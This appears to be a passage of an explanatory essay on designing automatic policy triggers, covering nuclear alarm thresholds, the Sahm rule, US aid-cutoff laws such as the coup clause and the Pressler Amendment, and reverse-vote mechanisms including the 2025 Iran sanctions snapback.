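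Distrust of an alarm can also cause missed events. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The others were right to ignore it, but officers used to dismissing false orders might also dismiss a genuine one.

### Starting with steps that can be reversed

A response with several steps can have a different threshold for each. Starting a bomber's engines on a false alarm wastes fuel and some sleep, while leaving the aircraft on the ground in a real attack could mean losing it. The first loss is tiny compared with the second, so Strategic Air Command could reasonably order this step on weak evidence that would not have justified a launch.

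A step that is easy to reverse may still be risky if an adversary can see it. After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and raise their own, starting a chain reaction. A US defence official would not rule this out and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. F should include the risk of such a reaction, which makes it larger than it first appears, even for a first step that is easy to reverse.

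The Soviet Union also divided its response into steps. In peacetime, its nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. Soviet leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for transmitting a launch order. Because this command launched nothing, they could send it in response to an early-warning alarm. They would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch. Podvig therefore considers the danger of the 1983 alarm "somewhat exaggerated", because even if Petrov's superiors had believed it, the most they would have done was send the preliminary command.

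Waiting for explosions created a different danger, which was that the first ones might kill everyone with authority to retaliate. The system known as Perimeter was a backup for that case. As far as is known, a reserve command post could issue the launch order if the following conditions were met:

- the leaders had already sent the preliminary command;
- there was confirmation of nuclear explosions;
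- the post had established the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

Special command rockets could then transmit the order directly to the missile silos.

Accounts differ on how automatic this was. Blair (1993), who studied nuclear command systems, described the Russian launch as automatic and wrote that American commanders had long had authority to retaliate in similar circumstances. Podvig cites 1980s Soviet documents on a proposed automatic mode that the government would switch on in a crisis, after warning the adversary. The proposal did not win enough support among the leadership, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. Podvig's account is probably more reliable because it draws on these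 documents.

Two of Perimeter's conditions, the loss of the leadership and a nuclear explosion, were not independent, because one accidental nuclear explosion in Moscow could have met both. The preliminary command was the better protection against a false trigger, because the leaders had to send it while they were still alive and able to judge the danger.

### The Sahm rule

Drafters can also require a signal to last for some time before it counts. On 28 May 1980, the chip fault that caused the June alarms put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds, and nobody convened a conference. With missiles possibly minutes away, officers cannot wait much longer than that. Economic policy usually allows more time, although a long waiting period can delay urgent help, as happened with the World Bank's pandemic bonds in 2020.

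In 2019 the American economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger for sending automatic payments to households at the start of a recession. A government normally has to notice a recession and then pass a law before it can send any money, and the trigger was meant to shorten both delays. It uses the national unemployment rate:

S = latest three-month average − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months.

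The trigger is met when S reaches 0.5 percentage points. Averaging over three months works as a minimum duration. If unemployment jumps by 0.6 points for one month and then falls back, the average rises by only 0.2 points and the trigger is not met. Averaging also delays the trigger slightly. If unemployment has been steady and starts rising by 0.2 points a month, it is up 0.6 points by the third month, but the average is not up by more than 0.5 points until the fourth.

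In past data, the rule identified all eight American recessions between 1970 and 2020, generally within a few months of their start, and gave no false signals in between. In July 2024, unemployment reached 4.3%, after 4.0% in May and 4.1% in June. The three-month average was 4.13%, against a low of 3.6% a year earlier, so S was 0.53, which triggered the rule.

No recession followed. The economy kept growing through the rest of 2024, and by the autumn S had fallen below 0.5. Sahm had warned at the time that the signal might be misleading. Unemployment can rise because employers are cutting jobs, as in a typical recession, or because people are joining the workforce faster than employers can hire them. The rule could not distinguish these two causes, and immigration had recently added many workers.

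Congress had never adopted the payments, so the false signal cost the government nothing. If they had been law, households would have received money meant for a recession while the economy was growing and inflation was still above the central bank's target. The trigger has been right eight times out of nine, so by the formula above, the payments would still be worthwhile unless a mistaken round did more than eight times as much harm as a timely round did good.

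### Testing a rule on few events

That calculation is weak because it rests on only eight recessions. A rule that catches only 70% of recessions would still have about a 6% chance of catching eight in a row. Drafters also usually test several rules against past data, trying different measurements, averaging periods and thresholds, and keep the combination that works best. If they tried fifty rules that each caught 70% of recessions, and the rules succeeded or failed independently, there would be a 95% chance that at least one caught all eight. Variations on a rule tend to succeed and fail together, so the real chance is lower, but the chosen rule's record will still overstate its reliability.

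This danger grows with each exception or extra condition. After the Sahm rule's one failure in 2024, for example, it would be easy to amend the rule to ignore rises in unemployment when the workforce is growing quickly. The amended rule would have a perfect record again, but only because its author already knew about the failure. It might also miss the next recession if immigration was high when it began.

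A fairer test uses data that drafters did not use to write the rule, such as figures from other countries or earlier decades. It should also use the figures that officials would have had at the time, because statistics offices often revise them later. Drafters can then move the threshold slightly to see whether the results change much. If a threshold of 0.5 works perfectly but 0.4 and 0.6 both do badly, the success at 0.5 was probably luck. Even a careful test cannot show how people will behave once money or sanctions depend on the measurement, giving some of them a reason to manipulate it.

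For some dangers, past records can help estimate the rate of false triggers but not the rate of missed events. American warning officers had thousands of harmless detections to work from, but they had never seen a real Soviet attack, so they could not measure how often their system would miss one.

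## Deciding who declares that the condition has been met

Even a well-chosen threshold has no effect if the official or body responsible for declaring that it has been met declines to do so. American foreign policy offers unusually clear examples, because Congress has several times ordered aid cuts or sanctions under set conditions and left the president or the State Department to determine whether those conditions had been met.

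### The coup clause

Since the 1980s, Congress's annual foreign aid laws have restricted aid to governments that come to power in a coup. The current clause, Section 7008, applies when a "duly elected head of government" is deposed by a military coup or a coup "in which the military plays a decisive role". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the law does not define "duly elected" and sets no deadline or format for a finding that a coup has occurred. Once officials invoke the clause, they can lift the restrictions only by certifying that a democratically elected government has taken office.

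On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first freely elected president. Egypt was receiving about $1.55 billion a year in American aid, including $1.3 billion for the military, according to ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013). Three weeks later the Obama administration announced that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had taken place, and that it would not decide. *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday* (Wittes, 2013) reproduced the press briefing at which State Department spokeswoman Jen Psaki defended this position. Reporters asked why the administration had not gone to Congress for a waiver, and whether it had reached a conclusion in private. "We have determined that we do not need to make a determination," she said.

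Harrison (2023), a former Defense Department lawyer, points out in *Impacts of Section 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger* that the restriction depends on the facts, not on whether officials use the word "coup". But its wording gave nobody else the job of applying it if the State Department did not.

Arab News reported that officials later told congressional staff they had quietly decided to respect the ban on aid to Egypt, though they still would not call the event a coup. After coups in Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010, they had similarly suspended aid without invoking the clause, which left them free to restart programmes when they chose. In Honduras they argued that the army's removal of the president was a coup but not a "military coup", because the legislature and the courts had endorsed it. In Niger they suggested that the president was no longer "duly elected",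 because he had extended his own rule.

Niger had another coup on 26 July 2023, when the presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The United States had about 1,100 troops in the country and flew surveillance aircraft from bases there. It paused nearly $200 million of aid on 5 August, according to a State Department announcement carried by allAfrica, but did not declare that a coup had taken place until 10 October, 76 days after the event. The Hindu quoted a senior official as saying that the United States had by then "exhausted all available avenues to preserve constitutional order".

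According to Harrison, officials delayed to keep their options open in case the coup collapsed. They had waited nearly four weeks after a coup in Burkina Faso the year before, probably for the same reason. The 76-day delay in Niger weakened the penalty less than its length suggests, because much of the money was already on hold. It also achieved little, since the soldiers stayed in power and ended military cooperation with the United States in March 2024. The European Union had cut off its aid at once, but that did not restore Bazoum to power either.

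### The Pressler Amendment

Congress can prevent a president from avoiding a response through silence by making the response automatic unless the president acts. The Pressler Amendment, which President Reagan signed in August 1985, took this approach to Pakistan. According to the text printed by Penguin India, Pakistan could receive no aid or military equipment in any fiscal year unless the president certified in writing that it "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would come to possess one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* observes that the first certification was about a fact and the second was a judgment.

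Presidents gave both every year until 1989. Pakistan was the main route for American support to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and cutting off aid would have put that route at risk. American officials knew a good deal about the nuclear programme. In 1982 a presidential envoy, Vernon Walters, told Pakistan's ruler, General Zia, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about it, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Zia later promised Reagan that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5%, a level far too low for a bomb. In August 1987 a senior State Department official told Zia that American information showed enrichment above 90%.

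The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) documents the argument inside the government in 1987 over when to certify. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, asked Reagan to delay certifying to keep up the pressure on Pakistan. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying at once. Reagan certified on 17 December 1987, the same day that a jury convicted Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani, of conspiracy in a scheme to buy nuclear materials in the United States.

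Reagan's statement could have been true. A country can have weapons-grade uranium, and even bomb parts, before it has a device, and the amendment's condition covered only possession of a device. That narrow condition let aid continue while Pakistan completed most of the steps towards a bomb.

President Bush gave the last certification in October 1989 and withheld certification a year later. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Nuclear Concerns Endanger Pakistan Aid* said that about $500 million in aid was at stake and that the administration was reportedly asking Congress for a six-month waiver at the same time. Pressler (1995) told the Senate that Pakistan also did not receive 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered.

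The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan probably made it easier for Bush to stop certifying Pakistan by reducing his need for its help. But it can't be the whole explanation, because he certified Pakistan nearly eight months after the last Soviet troops had left. The nuclear finding also had substance. In later talks on restoring aid, recorded in the diplomatic file *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), Pakistani officials said that domestic politics prevented them from destroying the nuclear cores they held.

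Reagan was more candid under a second law, the Solarz Amendment, which cut aid to countries that illegally sought nuclear-weapons materials in the United States but let the president waive the penalty. In January 1988 he accepted that it applied to the Pervez case, then waived it on security grounds. Pakistan kept its aid under both laws, but the Pressler Amendment had no waiver, so Reagan could continue aid only by vouching for Pakistan. The comparison is imperfect because a jury had just established the facts about Pervez in open court.

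Presidents have much less discretion over whether to declare that a condition has been met when the event is public. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 May 1998, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, the United States imposed sanctions on 30 May.

### A deadline without a penalty

Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991, the US president has 60 days to determine whether a foreign government has used such weapons after the executive branch receives "persuasive information" pointing to a substantial possibility that it has. If the president determines that it has, a first set of sanctions follows. A harsher set follows after three months unless the president certifies that the government has stopped, has given reliable assurances and will allow inspections. The president can waive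 sanctions under certain conditions.

On 4 March 2018, Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's prime minister, Theresa May, told parliament on 12 March that Russia was very probably responsible, and two weeks later the United States expelled 60 Russian officials. The 60-day deadline for a US finding, counted from her statement, was 11 May. The State Department made its finding on 6 August, 155 days after the poisoning. The second set of sanctions was due in November but was not imposed until the following August.

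A government does not normally expel 60 officials over an accusation it disbelieves, so doubt about the facts can't explain the delay. The weakness was in the law, which sets no consequence if the president misses the deadline. Officials can also argue about when the 60 days began, since they judge for themselves whether the information is persuasive. The deadline still had some value, because it gave members of Congress a specific breach to complain about.

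### Five kinds of determiner

In all these cases, an elected leader or an official who answered to one decided whether the condition had been met. Drafters can also assign that decision to a court, a technical body, or any single party to the agreement, or tie the trigger to a published statistic.

| Determiner | Speed | Independence | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | Hours if willing, otherwise no limit | Low, because the leader bears the political cost of responding | Silence, delay or a narrow reading of the condition |
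| Court | Often years, though interim orders can take weeks | High if judges are secure in their posts | The ruling comes too late, or nobody is entitled to bring the case |
| Technical body | Weeks to months | Fairly high, but governments control its access and funds | It reports the facts without saying who is responsible |
| Any single party | Days | None, since the party has its own interest in the outcome | A false trigger, or one pulled in bad faith |
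| Published statistic | A fixed date | High if politicians can't interfere with the statistics office | The number is right but does not mean what drafters assumed |

International courts can act within weeks or take years. Bosnia brought a genocide case against Yugoslavia at the International Court of Justice in March 1993, during the war. The court ordered interim measures in less than three weeks but did not give its final judgment until 2007.

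Technical bodies are usually quicker. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors the treaty banning such weapons, confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison 39 days after the attack, almost four months before the American finding. Its experts had no mandate to say who had used the poison. They were invited by Britain, the country attacked. A technical body is in a weaker position when it depends on the suspect for access, as outside evaluators working inside AI companies do. A country's constitution may also limit who can make the decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court struck down budget cuts that relied on findings by an official whom Congress could remove.

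If any single party can declare that the condition has been met, a majority that would rather ignore it can't prevent the declaration. This is the appeal of letting one state start snapback. But it offers almost no protection against a state that wants the response for other reasons. Using a statistic as the trigger avoids that problem, but a statistic doesn't show why it has moved, as the Sahm rule's false signal in 2024 demonstrated.

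### The Baruch Plan

Sovereign states can find it harder to agree on who decides whether the condition has been met than to agree on the response. The United Nations Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council veto enforcement, including enforcement against itself. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an exception for atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member could veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

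The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then arrange controls, and the veto would stay. In December the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approach could not work without Soviet consent.

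In the American view, the veto made the agreement useless. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs and would be giving them up in exchange for a promise. If the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret, it could veto any punishment.

As the vote showed, the Soviet Union had one ally in a body of twelve, and it worried that a majority friendly to Washington could find it in breach and authorise action against it. The United States would meanwhile have kept its bombs during a transition whose length the same majority would largely have decided. Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any plan that would have ended it, but even a Soviet leader without one would have had good reason to object to this plan.

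Removing the veto might also have achieved less than Baruch hoped. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft, thought punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rule. That draft relied on spreading atomic plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and time to respond.

### How much discretion to leave

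Leaders sometimes have good reasons not to declare that a condition has been met. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) warns that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into an accomplished fact. Cutting off aid can also end the influence it provides. Reagan told Congress that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Don't Cut US Aid To Pakistan* argued in 1990 that stopping it would remove the last restraints. Pakistan tested a bomb eight years after the cut-off, though it had also enriched uranium to weapons grade while receiving aid. A fixed rule may also suit some situations badly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Egypt, Obama, Coups and Law* notes that the coup clause stopped Washington from helping a government in Mali against al-Qaeda.

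Leaders are most tempted to use discretion when the offender matters to them, and backing out of those cases alone can turn a worthwhile trigger into a net loss, as in the earlier worked example. Others also notice when leaders back out. A reporter at the Egypt briefing suggested that generals elsewhere might now remove an elected president without fear of losing aid.

Drafters can keep most of the benefits of discretion by having one body decide whether the condition has been met and letting a leader waive the response, but only openly. A waiver alone is not enough. Congress added one to the coup clause in December 2022, partly to make findings more consistent and transparent, but the Niger finding still took 76 days. The same department controlled both the finding and the waiver, and it had no deadline for either.

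A deadline works better if it runs from an event that outsiders can see, such as the day soldiers detain a president, and if the law sets a *default finding* that applies when nobody decides in time. The formula in the previous section can help to choose the default. The condition should count as met if the evidence that starts the deadline already puts the chance of a real danger above F/(F + B), or about 14% with the invented figures used there. If a mistaken response would be disastrous, the default should be that the condition has not been met.

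The Pressler Amendment cut off aid to Pakistan by default unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and presidents avoided the cutoff by certifying. A law with such a default should therefore also require the president to publish reasons. If Reagan had been required to explain what he knew about Pakistan's uranium enrichment, he could still have certified that it had no device, but Congress would have seen how little the certification covered. When the evidence is secret, a committee of legislators can read the full reasons.

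If these rules had applied to Niger with a 30-day deadline, they would have stopped aid on 25 August 2023 unless the secretary of state had found that no coup had taken place or waived the ban for particular programmes. Diplomats would have had a month to try to reverse the coup. The main risk is that waivers become routine. Representative James Leach warned in 1987 that the Solarz Amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". If each waiver expired after a few months, the leader would at least have to justify it again as the facts changed.

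## Designing the response: measures that take effect unless someone stops them

Declaring that a condition has been met achieves little if the response then needs a vote that its opponents can block. One solution is a *reverse vote*, in which the response takes effect unless enough members vote against it. Division or indecision among members is then no longer enough to prevent it.

### Who needs a majority

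A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A country that wants to avoid new sanctions therefore needs only one permanent member it can rely on to veto them. Suppose instead that sanctions will return unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted. Under the same voting rules, the opponents of sanctions now need nine votes and no veto, and any permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution.

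The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union have also used reverse votes. In the EU, blocking a measure takes a "qualified majority", which is roughly 55% of the voting countries, representing 65% of the combined population of all the voting countries.

| Response | Under an ordinary vote, it fails if | Under a reverse vote, it fails only if |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran | one permanent member vetoes it, or fewer than nine members support it | nine members vote to keep sanctions lifted and no permanent member vetoes that |
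| WTO trade ruling | any member objects, including the loser | every member present agrees to reject it, including the winner |
| EU fine for an excessive deficit | its supporters lack a qualified majority | its opponents have a qualified majority |

Reversing the vote also changes the effect of abstaining. A government that abstains to avoid taking sides makes an ordinary sanctions resolution harder to pass, but under a reversed vote its abstention helps suspended sanctions return.

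### How snapback worked

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, and the Council agreed to lift the sanctions. If Iran later broke the deal, a permanent member might veto any attempt to reimpose them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association gives this as the reason for snapback in an interview for Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*.

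The procedure is in paragraphs 11 to 13 of Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

1. A state that is a participant in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
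3. If the state that gave notice reports within the 30 days that the issue has been resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. Otherwise, unless the Council has adopted the resolution, all the provisions of six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

Russia could not veto the return of sanctions on Iran because their return did not require a vote. Only a new resolution could keep the sanctions lifted, and Britain, France or the United States could veto it. Germany, which has no veto, could start the 30-day period but would need other members' votes to block such a resolution.

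Any single participant could trigger snapback if it believed Iran was at fault. Under the deal, a joint commission first had up to 35 days to settle a complaint, but no court or technical body had to confirm the participant's judgment. Russia and China accepted this arrangement for a limited time. Resolution 2231, including snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

### The American attempt of 2020

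President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. On 20 August 2020 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, nevertheless gave the Council notice under paragraph 11. The United States argued that paragraph 10 of the resolution lists it among the participants, and that nobody had amended the text.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members wrote to its president to reject the notice, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). They argued that a state that had left the deal could not use its provisions. The president, Indonesia's ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani, said he was "not in the position to take further action". Niger took over the presidency in September and stood by his decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

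The Council never voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so the United States announced on 19 September that they had returned. Almost no other government agreed. The following February the Biden administration withdrew the American letters and told the Council that the sanctions "remain terminated", VOA reported.

The American reading had some support in the text, but the resolution did not specify who would decide whether a notice was valid. The other members decided by ignoring the American notice. Their refusal probably prevented an abuse, since the United States had broken the deal before Iran began to exceed its limits. It also showed that even a response that needs no vote depends on officials and governments accepting that it has begun.

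### The notice of August 2025

France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, had never left the deal. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the E3 (2025) cited more than 60 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. Iran had 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. More than 400 kilograms of this was enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and the inspectors could not account for it. Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June.

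When the E3 (2025) gave notice on 28 August, each state was "acting individually", so Iran would probably have had to satisfy all three to stop the process. On the timing, Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains that the three wanted to finish before October, when Russia would take over the Council's presidency and the resolution would expire. An expiry date can push governments to use a trigger they might otherwise have kept in reserve.

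The E3 had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The threat had some effect. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on arrangements for renewed inspections, but the Europeans did not get the dates they wanted for access to the bombed sites.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution, submitted by South Korea as president, to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short, so it failed without a veto. Voting on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to impose new ones, changed the result, because the same nine members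 would have been just enough to pass new sanctions but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal for six months failed by the same vote. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 27–28 September. Accounts give both dates because it was still the evening of the 27th in New York.

### In force but disputed

Iran called the sanctions illegal. President Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran announced that it would suspend the Cairo arrangement (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The return of sanctions therefore helped to end an inspections agreement that the threat of sanctions had helped to produce.

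Russia and China denied that the snapback had taken place. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Both governments argued that the E3 had no right to give notice. Iran said that the E3 had lost that right by breaking their own commitments, and Russia added that they had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. On this view, the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good.

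The E3's legal argument is stronger. Paragraph 11 required only that a participant give notice of what it believed, and the E3 were still participants. UN staff also treat the sanctions as having been in force since 27 September 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. If the sanctions are in force, they bind every UN member, including Russia and China.

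The practical effect has been much smaller. The UN reissued its list of sanctioned people and companies on 28 September, and the EU quickly passed the regulations its members needed (Iran Watch, 2025). But a committee of Council members supervises the sanctions, supported by a panel of independent experts, and most of the committee's decisions need consensus. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how little the committee had done by June 2026. In September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the experts' mandate, although eleven members supported it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

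| Step | What it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the sanctions | No vote | In force from 27–28 September 2025 |
| Restoring the committee | No vote | Restored, but held no meetings in its first eight months |
| Appointing the experts | Consensus | Russia and China blocked all eight nominees |
| Updating the sanctions list | Consensus | Russia and China blocked an American proposal |
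| Discussing the committee's work in the Council | Nine votes, with no veto allowed | Went ahead in March and June 2026, by 11 votes to 2 |
| Extending the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed in September 2026 |

The steps that needed no vote and the meetings that nobody could veto went ahead, but the steps that needed Russian and Chinese consent did not. The 2015 negotiators had arranged for the sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, but they left the ordinary rules in place for supervising the sanctions. They could have provided that the secretary-general's nominees to the panel would serve unless the Council voted against them, and that the panel would last as long as the sanctions, though Russia and China might not have agreed.

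The dispute also affected unrelated work. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the Council had still not agreed on leaders for any of its committees by August 2026, the longest such delay in its history, because members could not agree on who should lead the Iran committee. Governments that lose a reverse vote can try to block other decisions.

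It is hard to measure how far states have obeyed the sanctions, partly because no panel reports on compliance. Russia and China have told the committee that they don't consider themselves bound. The United States accuses Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of the restored arms restrictions, according to VOA. By October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

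The economic effect is also unclear. Davenport had expected it to be small, because American sanctions had ended most of Iran's permitted trade years earlier. The war that Israel and the United States began against Iran in February 2026 makes this effect even harder to isolate. By September 2026 the sanctions had not restored inspections, and the IAEA still could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium.

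### Trade rulings and deficit fines

The WTO's reverse vote worked well for two decades before failing in much the same way. Under the previous trade system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member agrees to reject it, and the winner has no reason to agree. If the loser does not comply, the same rule applies to the winner's request to retaliate with tariffs.

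However, appointing appeal judges still required ordinary consensus among members. The United States, which thought the judges were exceeding their powers, blocked new appointments, and from December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. A ruling can't take effect while it is under appeal, so a country that lost could now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing. As with Iran's panel of experts, a government that could not block the response directly blocked the appointments it depended on.

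In 2011, during the debt crisis, the EU adopted a reverse vote on fines for euro countries that failed to correct excessive deficits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, would recommend a fine, normally 0.2% of national income. The fine would take effect unless a qualified majority of finance ministers rejected it within ten days. Under the older rules, ministers had to vote to penalize a colleague's country, and they had never fined one.

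The cases of Spain and Portugal tested this. Portugal's 2015 deficit was 4.4% of national income, when it was supposed to be below 3%, and Spain's was about 5%, above its target of 4.2%. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that neither government had taken effective action. The full fine would have been about €2 billion for Spain and a little under €400 million for Portugal.

But the rules also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none, and it recommended zero. It cited the difficult economic conditions and the reforms both countries had already made. The reverse vote then favoured leniency, because ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation. The zero fines took effect in August.

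A reverse vote makes a proposal hard to stop, so it gives more power to whoever writes the proposal. In the Iranian case, any one of several governments could start the process, and most of them could not stop another from doing so. The EU relied on a single body, the Commission, which also had to maintain good relations with the governments it was judging. If the Commission could have cut a fine by no more than half, for example, the penalty would have been more certain, but ministers might have been less willing to find a country at fault.

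### Sanctions with no vote at all

The Glenn Amendment, an American law, went further than a reverse vote. Under the version in force in 1998, if a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device, the president had to cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit to that country. He also had to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank and stop American banks from lending to its government. He could delay the sanctions briefly but could not waive them.

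The law produced a quick response. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on the 13th. Pakistan tested on 28 May and faced sanctions two days later. Under the Pressler Amendment, by contrast, it had been certified for years.

The law did not deter India or Pakistan. Indian leaders knew about it and tested anyway. Pakistan's leaders had just watched the United States carry out the threat against India, so they had little reason to doubt it. Clinton also telephoned their prime minister repeatedly to urge restraint, but they evidently thought that failing to answer India's tests would be worse. Even a believable threat fails if the other side is willing to accept the penalty. The law may still have discouraged earlier tests, or tests by other countries.

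Once the tests had taken place, the sanctions had no clear purpose, because neither country could undo a test and the law set no condition that either could meet to get the sanctions lifted. They also hurt some Americans, since Pakistan was a major buyer of wheat from the Pacific Northwest and relied on American export credits to pay for it. In July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt those credits. Clinton signed this first exemption on July 14, less than seven weeks after Pakistan's tests and in time for a Pakistani wheat purchase the next day.

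A broader waiver followed in October. Clinton used it in November to restore trade finance and bank lending to both countries, partly to reward their statements that they would not test again. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The waivers let American diplomats offer sanctions relief in exchange for restraint, which the original law had not. But Congress created them after the tests, under pressure from farmers and exporters, so the next country considering a test could reasonably expect the sanctions to be brief. If the original law had listed conditions for lifting the sanctions, such as signing a treaty against further tests, the same relief would have looked less like backing down.

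### Budget cuts that were meant to be a threat

Congress has also used automatic triggers on itself. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of December 1985 set a falling limit on the federal deficit that would reach zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was more than $10 billion above the limit, automatic cuts would make up the difference, half from the military and half from other programmes. Social Security pensions, interest on the debt and several programmes for the poor were exempt. The act's sponsors hoped that the prospect of such crude cuts would make Congress and the president agree on better ones.

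The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in 1986. That July, the Supreme Court's decision in *Bowsher v. Synar* barred the official who was supposed to determine the size of the cuts from doing so. Congress voted to confirm the cuts already made, and in 1987 it gave the job to the White House budget office and set easier targets.

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
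|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The deficit was above the target every year, yet the automatic cuts were usually small or did not happen at all. The cuts depended on a deficit forecast made around the start of the fiscal year. An administration that assumed strong growth could forecast more tax revenue and a smaller deficit, and after 1987 its own budget office made the forecast that determined whether cuts were triggered. If revenue then fell short, the law did not require further cuts that year or carry the excess over into the next year's target.

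By 1990 the economy was weakening and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks was rising, so optimistic forecasts could no longer hide the gap between the deficit and its target. Meeting the 1991 target would have meant cutting the covered programmes by about a third. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the law instead. The new rules limited annual spending and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts or benefits. Legislators control those decisions, but a recession can raise the deficit whatever they do.

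The Budget Control Act of August 2011, which ended a confrontation over the government's borrowing limit, again relied on an unpleasant threat. It gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until late November to find at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts of about that size would begin in January 2013, split between military and other spending as before. The military cuts were meant to worry Republicans, and the other cuts were meant to worry Democrats.

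The committee failed, and the cuts began on 1 March 2013 after Congress put them off for two months. They reduced that year's budget by $85 billion, including cuts of about 8% to most military programmes and 5% to most other programmes that Congress funds each year.

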